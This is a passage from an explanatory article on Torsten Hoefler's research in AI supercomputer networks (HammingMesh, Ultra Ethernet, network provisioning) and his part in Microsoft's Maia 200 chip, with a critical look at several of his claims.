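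The torus is cheaper still, but a training job on it needs a solid block of accelerators, and one failure can break up the block. On HammingMesh, a job can use rows 1, 2 and 4 and columns 1, 2 and 4 as if they were adjacent. Hoefler and colleagues tested job placement on HammingMesh with job sizes from a cluster of 6,742 GPUs at Alibaba. A simple placement method filled about 90% of the boards, and more than 98% when it could rotate jobs and place the largest first.

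HammingMesh is weaker when every accelerator has to send data to every other. This happens in recommendation systems and in mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the model. HammingMesh can also slow down ordinary language models. One training step of GPT-3 took 34.8 milliseconds on the nonblocking fat tree, 41.7 on HammingMesh with 2 × 2 boards and 49.9 with 4 × 4 boards.

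A slower network also leaves expensive accelerators idle. For 1,024 accelerators, HammingMesh with 4 × 4 boards costs 2.7 million dollars and the fat tree costs 25.3 million. At the GPT-3 speeds above, HammingMesh gives more training per dollar of hardware only if each accelerator costs less than about 48,000 dollars. For image recognition with ResNet-152, where the step times differed by less than 1%, it gives more training per dollar whatever the accelerators cost.

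In slides for his talk *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models*, Hoefler (2025) advertised HammingMesh as offering "10-15x cheaper bandwidth than today's topologies". This roughly matches the HammingMesh paper's allreduce figures for 4 × 4 boards, but for all-to-all traffic the advantage was at most a factor of 1.7. He also told ACM that the network of Google's later TPUv4 chips was topologically equivalent to HammingMesh. Both networks join local blocks through switches, but Google's blocks are three-dimensional and its optical switches set up fixed connections for each job.

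### Ultra Ethernet: a standard for AI networks

A topology determines which paths exist, but the computers also need rules for using them. Ultra Ethernet is a set of rules for AI and HPC, based on Ethernet, the most common type of network in data centres. AMD, Arista, Broadcom, Cisco, Eviden, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft founded the consortium behind it in 2023, and the consortium released version 1.0 in June 2025. In slides from September 2025, Hoefler listed 10 steering companies, 26 general members and 54 contributors.

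The main changes are in the transport layer, which gets messages reliably from one computer to another. They concern three problems:

- Routing. A message travels as many small packets. Ethernet switches normally send all the packets of a connection along one path, so two heavy streams can share a link while the next link is empty. Ultra Ethernet lets the sender vary a number in the packet's header, which spreads a single message over many paths. The receiver accepts the packets in any order.
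- Congestion control. When too many packets are waiting, a switch marks some of them as they leave. The receiver reports the marks, and the sender slows down or tries other paths. A receiver can also limit how much each sender may transmit, which helps when many computers send to one.
- Lost packets. Older systems often resend the missing packet and everything after it. If packet 10 of 1,000 goes missing, they resend 991 packets, while Ultra Ethernet resends one. To detect losses quickly, an overloaded switch can cut off a packet's contents and forward only the header, so that the receiver knows at once what is missing.

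Cutting packets is optional. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that switches only have to support multiple paths and basic congestion marks, which many already do, so data centres can introduce the new system gradually. Computers also don't need to set up a connection in advance, because the first packet to arrive creates it.

Hoefler co-chaired the working group for the transport layer. According to his slides, the group had grown to more than 800 members, so the consortium's specification is the work of many engineers and companies.

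### When more bandwidth stops paying

Faster network links cost more, so buyers need to know whether their programs will benefit. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026), which Hoefler wrote with seven co-authors, studies this using recordings of real AI workloads. These include the training of Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model from xAI, on 4,096 GPUs in Microsoft's cloud, and smaller workloads on Alps.

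The team reconstructed every calculation and message from each recording and noted which had to wait for which. This gave more than 16 billion operations for Grok. They then used the LogGP cost model to calculate the shortest possible running time for different latencies and bandwidths.

The method rests on the fact that only the slowest chain of operations determines the running time. Suppose one chain has 10 milliseconds of calculation and no messages, while another has 6 milliseconds of calculation and 1,000 messages in a row. With latency L, the running time is

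T = max(10 ms, 6 ms + 1,000 × L).

Latency makes no difference below 4 microseconds, but each microsecond above that adds a millisecond. A real workload has a huge number of chains, so the team used linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under many constraints, to find the slowest one.

Doing this for the whole Grok recording at once would have taken an estimated 34 terabytes of memory. But training repeats the same collective operations. One step of the smaller model Llama 8B had 202 operations of only 15 different kinds. The team analysed each kind once and combined the results, which reduced the memory for Grok to about 200 gigabytes. Across eight sizes of the Grok workload, the predictions differed from measured times by about 9% on average.

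The workloads had very different needs:

| Workload | Effect of bandwidth | Effect of latency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, training on 128 GPUs | Large below 200 gigabits per second, small above 800 | Small up to about 100 microseconds |
| Grok, training on 4,096 GPUs | Almost none | Small up to about 50 microseconds, then large |
| Llama 8B, answering users on 8 GPUs | Very small | Small |

For Llama 70B, raising the bandwidth from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the time per step. Raising it from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the cost of the network and saved little time. More bandwidth was therefore no longer worth the cost beyond about 800 gigabits per second, but only for this model on 128 GPUs. Bonato and colleagues estimated the costs for a network of 4,096 GPUs, so the comparison assumes that a larger run would behave the same way.

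At high latencies, Grok's slowest chain contained about 22,500 consecutive messages. With a latency of one millisecond, a step took about 31 seconds instead of 11. Latency inside a modern AI data centre is usually below 50 microseconds, so this slowdown matters mainly for training spread over several sites.

These results don't contradict HammingMesh, whose example accelerator has 6,400 gigabits per second of bandwidth. Bonato and colleagues varied only the links between nodes. Inside a node, GPUs exchange data at more than 4,800 gigabits per second, so these systems also keep the heaviest traffic local.

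Real networks may need more capacity than the study suggests, because its model leaves out congestion. The team estimated that Grok would slow down by 5% if 10% of messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5. But they got this figure by averaging the running times for a fast and a slow network. In practice, one late message can hold up thousands of GPUs, so the true effect could be much larger. The study also keeps the speed of the GPUs fixed. Faster GPUs would finish their calculations sooner, so less of the communication could overlap with them, and bandwidth above 800 gigabits per second could become worthwhile.

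## AI systems at Microsoft and CSCS, and his public views

Like faster links, giving the chips less data to store and move can speed up an AI system. Hoefler described to Russo two methods for reducing this data. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, and sparsification leaves out connections that a task doesn't need.

### Quantization

Programs normally store each number in 32 bits, and sometimes in 64. Hoefler argues that many of a model's parameters don't need such accuracy. The memory they take up is

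bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

*Maia 200* (Xu, Heddes and colleagues, 2026), a paper Hoefler co-wrote about a Microsoft AI chip, lists the matrices of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small public language model. The matrices contain about 7.07 billion parameters, which take up 28.3 gigabytes at 32 bits each, 14.1 at 16 bits, 7.1 at 8 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits.

Using less memory also makes the model faster, because the chip has to read all these parameters from its main memory to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Maia 200 reads about 7 terabytes per second, so reading them takes 2 milliseconds at 16 bits per parameter and about 0.5 milliseconds at 4 bits.

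Four bits allow only 16 codes. One 4-bit format on Maia 200 can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To cover other ranges, groups of 32 parameters share a scaling factor. For example, if a group contains 0.090, −0.047 and 0.013, and its factor is 1/64, dividing by the factor gives 5.76, −3.01 and 0.83, which round to 6, −3 and 1. The chip therefore works with 0.094, −0.047 and 0.016. The two larger values hardly change, but the smallest rises by a fifth.

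Rounding causes more trouble in training, where parameters change in many tiny steps. If a parameter is 1 and the next representable value is 1.5, adding 0.1 and rounding to the nearest value gives 1 again, no matter how many times the step is repeated. Maia 200 can instead round at random, so that 1.1 becomes 1.5 one time in five and 1 otherwise, which makes the result correct on average.

Xu and colleagues timed 6,143 matrix multiplications, of sizes common in running AI models, in a 16-bit and an 8-bit format:

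| | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak (trillion calculations per second) | 1,180 | 4,785 |
| Best result where calculation was the limit | 99.69% of peak | 96% of peak |
| Best result where memory was the limit | 51.4% of peak bandwidth | 56% of peak bandwidth |

The fastest 8-bit multiplications ran nearly four times as fast as the 16-bit ones, because the chip can do four times as many per cycle. That ratio is a design choice and differs on other chips. The tests measured only speed, not how much accuracy a model loses with fewer bits.

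### Sparsification

Developers can remove individual connections by setting their parameters to zero. They can also build a model that uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, as mixture-of-experts models do.

Maia 200 supports formats in which at most 8, or at most 4, of every 16 parameters are nonzero. Leaving out the zeros saves memory, but the positions of the remaining parameters must also be stored. Sixteen 4-bit parameters normally take 64 bits. Storing only eight takes 32 bits, plus another 16 if a 16-bit map marks their positions. The total is then 48 bits, so leaving out half the parameters saves only a quarter of the memory.

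Maia 200 can load data stored without its zeros and put the zeros back at full speed during loading. Leaving the zeros out of the stored data reduces storage and traffic, but the chip still multiplies by them.

### The claim of a 10- to 1,000-fold speedup

Hoefler told Russo that he and his collaborators pioneered the selective use of 4 or 8 bits in 2017, and that this approach made training ten times faster. His range of 10 to 1,000 covers all the work behind the ACM prize.

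A tenfold gain in calculation is plausible on hardware built for it. Maia 200 does eight times as many multiplications per cycle with 4 bits as with 16. But the gain for a whole training run is usually smaller. If a step spends 80 milliseconds calculating and then 20 communicating, calculating ten times faster shortens it from 100 milliseconds to 28, a speedup of 3.6.

Reaching 1,000 would require several large gains that act on different parts of the same program. Measurements from his papers support many of the individual gains, but they come from different programs and machines, so multiplying them would be misleading. The estimate also lacks a base case, which Hoefler's own first benchmarking rule requires.

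### Advisory work for Microsoft and others

Hoefler has advised Microsoft on quantum computing and AI systems since 2017. During his sabbatical there in 2019, he helped start several AI supercomputing projects. One led to Maia 100, the company's first AI accelerator, which Microsoft announced in November 2023.

Its successor, Maia 200, followed in January 2026. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes it as Microsoft's first chip and system designed specifically for inference, or running a trained model to answer users. The first chips went to data centres in Iowa, with the Phoenix area next, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026).

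Hoefler has also advised the supercomputer maker Cray on networks and became a senior fellow of ADIA Lab in 2023. He has sat on the executive committee of SIGHPC, ACM's special interest group for high-performance computing, since its founding in 2011.

### How Maia 200 moves data and calculates

A language model first processes the whole prompt and produces one token, then generates the rest one by one. To avoid repeating work, it keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a KV cache. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this cache takes up about 57 kilobytes per token, or 0.94 gigabytes for 16,384 tokens. A million tokens would need 57 gigabytes, four times as much as the model's 16-bit parameters. Xu and colleagues expect reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, to need hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens.

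In the second phase, memory is usually the bottleneck. For each token, the chip reads two bytes for every 16-bit parameter and uses the parameter in two calculations, a multiplication and an addition. That is one calculation per byte, while Maia 200 can do 169 in the time it takes to read a byte. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can use each parameter it reads for all of them. But it still has to read a separate KV cache for each user, and a service may have only 20 to 30 milliseconds to generate each token.

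Most processors have caches, small memories in which the hardware decides what data to keep. Maia 200 leaves this decision to the program. Most AI models read their data in an order that doesn't depend on the values, so software can plan every transfer in advance. Caches also need extra circuits to track their contents. Without these circuits, memory takes up less than 20% of Maia 200's area.

The chip has four clusters, each with nine or ten tiles. A tile contains a tensor unit that multiplies matrices, a vector processor for other calculations, 3 megabytes of memory for the tensor unit, and engines that copy data. A typical calculation runs as follows:

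1. A control processor queues the instructions, usually before the data has arrived.
2. A copying engine brings a block of data into the tile and can change its number format on the way. It then raises a counter, called a semaphore.
3. The tensor unit starts when the semaphore reaches a set value. It multiplies the block and raises another semaphore.
4. The vector processor can now work on the result. Meanwhile, the copying engine is already fetching more data.

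The tile's memory holds enough work to keep the tensor unit busy for over 700 cycles, about a third of a microsecond. Nonblocking collectives use the same principle between nodes, letting calculation continue while data travels. Xu and colleagues call the design a Software Defined Locally Accessed Dataflow Architecture (SDLA).

Data transfers are harder to plan for mixture-of-experts models, because each piece of data's destination becomes known only during the calculation. The vector processor computes the destination and sends it to the tile's control processor, which then starts transfers it prepared in advance.

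Each chip has 28 Ethernet links of 400 gigabits per second. Twenty lead directly to the three other chips on the same tray, and eight lead to switches that can join up to 6,144 chips. The layout is a variant of HammingMesh, so Hoefler's network research is now part of a commercial product. To transfer data, the receiving chip first gives the sender the address of a free piece of memory, and the sender writes directly to it, much like a "put" in MPI.

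Xu and colleagues tested an allgather, a collective operation in which every chip collects the data of all the others. On eight chips, it reached 94% of the theoretical bandwidth for large amounts of data and 78% of the limit set by latency for small amounts. This result shows that the links work well, but the test was too small to show how the network handles congestion among thousands of chips.

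The team also ran Qwen 2.5 7B, which generated 2,434 tokens per second from an input of 16,384 tokens. With 16-bit parameters, one chip at full memory speed could generate only about 500 tokens per second for a single text. The test therefore probably generated several texts at once, and its result doesn't show how quickly one user gets an answer.

According to Microsoft's internal data, Maia 200 costs 30% less and uses 15% less energy than any other AI accelerator in the company's fleet. Xu and colleagues also write that it outperforms comparable GPUs, but they deliberately leave out a direct comparison. Outsiders can't check either claim from the paper.

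### Hoefler's part in the design

Hoefler was one of many people who worked on Maia, and the evidence of his involvement is strongest for its network. The Maia 200 paper has 17 authors, all listed under Microsoft. The ten names before his are in alphabetical order, but his comes last, a position that often goes to a senior researcher who guided the work. The acknowledgements don't describe his role.

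Hoefler is one of four inventors on a 2024 patent for sending messages between chips, which Xu and colleagues cite as the source for Maia's transport protocol. He is also one of two inventors on a 2025 patent they cite, for reusing network paths that have recently worked well. Maia 200 uses a similar method. A third cited document, a 2024 patent application with eight inventors, covers how to assign work to the different parts of a chip.

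Xu, Ranjan and Hoefler's *Maia 200* (2026), a Microsoft post, describes the chip's dataflow design and Ethernet network. Hoefler did not write Microsoft's January post on the whole architecture or its October post, Borkar and Dighe's *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (2026), which covers the next chip.

It is therefore fair to call Hoefler a key designer of Maia's network. He may also have been central to the dataflow design, which, like his laboratory's DaCe, treats data movement separately from calculation, but the paper doesn't credit anyone with that idea.

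### Plans for 2027

In October 2026 Microsoft announced that it would install several gigawatts of Maia chips, starting in 2027, and make them the main inference system for its own products. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Maia 300 uses a single Ethernet network for both closely linked groups of chips and the wider system. Chips that process prompts can send the KV cache over this network to chips that generate the answers.

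Maia 200 draws up to 750 watts, so a gigawatt could power about 1.3 million of these chips at full load, not counting cooling and other equipment.

According to InfoQ, practitioners questioned Microsoft's headline figure for tokens per watt. Such a figure means little unless readers also know which model was run, how long the texts were and how long users waited. A chip that serves more users at once produces more tokens for the same energy, but each user may wait longer.

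### CSCS, Alps and Apertus

At CSCS, Hoefler belongs to the Architecture and Technology group and helps shape the centre's machine-learning strategy. When he took the post in 2023, he told Ulmer that the goal was to make AI's new capabilities available to researchers "as easily as possible".

Alps, which CSCS inaugurated in 2024, replaced an older supercomputer, Piz Daint. Software divides the machine's 10,752 processor-GPU chips into "vClusters", sections that different groups can set up in their own way (Netzwoche, *Mehr als ein Supercomputer*, 2026). The national weather service, MeteoSwiss, can therefore work differently from a university laboratory on the same machine. Cloud services, web portals and AI applications run on top of this software.

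Hoefler told Russo that some network principles he had helped develop were now the basis of machines like Alps. He probably meant his earlier research, since when he joined CSCS, Alps was due to open within about a year. His consulting for Cray is another possible link, because Alps uses Cray's Slingshot network.

In the same March 2025 interview, he called Alps the biggest AI-capable supercomputer in Europe. JUPITER in Germany is now larger. The team that won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling used 20,480 of its GPUs, nearly twice as many as Alps has.

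In September 2025, ETH Zurich, its sister university EPFL and CSCS released Apertus, an open language model they had trained on Alps. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Hoefler's post gave him a role in the strategy behind such projects, but that alone doesn't show what he contributed to the model.

### His views on Europe, data and science

Hoefler thinks Europe should not leave AI to others. In March 2025 he told Russo that his prize supported the ambition of "not letting the United States and China be the only ones" to drive the field. He cited the prize as evidence that researchers in Switzerland can do excellent and influential work.

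That is a good argument about research, but building AI at the largest scale also takes money, chips and electricity. Hoefler's own career shows the gap, since an American company put his network ideas into mass use. A gigawatt could power about 120 times as many Maia 200 chips as Alps has accelerators. Europe has kept building since he spoke, with projects such as JUPITER and Apertus, but on a much smaller scale than Microsoft plans.

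Hoefler also expected developers to run out of training data for language models soon and turn to synthetic data, which AI models produce. He thought reasoning models would then have to learn with little or no human supervision.

The main objection to synthetic data is that a model trained on its own output can learn its own mistakes and lose rare but important patterns. This is less of a problem in mathematics and programming, where software can check many answers and discard the wrong ones, than in subjects where only people can judge the result. Microsoft has since acted on the same idea. Its Superintelligence team was to use Maia 200 to generate synthetic data for the company's models, according to ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar*. This plan shows demand for synthetic data, but it doesn't show that such data can replace human text.

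Hoefler also told Russo that perhaps the biggest challenge was accepting that "we don't need to fully understand" how AI methods reach their results for them to work. He still expected these methods to speed up science, and mentioned his group's work on weather, climate and a model of the human skeleton for surgeons.

Thomas Schulthess, the director of CSCS, had been more cautious in 2023. He told Ulmer that researchers had yet to show, through "serious, reproducible research examples", how reliable AI methods were and how far they could complement or replace conventional simulation. The two views are compatible if scientists can test a method's results without understanding how it works. Forecasters can test a prediction of tomorrow's weather by waiting a day, but they can't do that for the climate in 2100. A surgeon needs to know before the operation whether a model is right about the patient.
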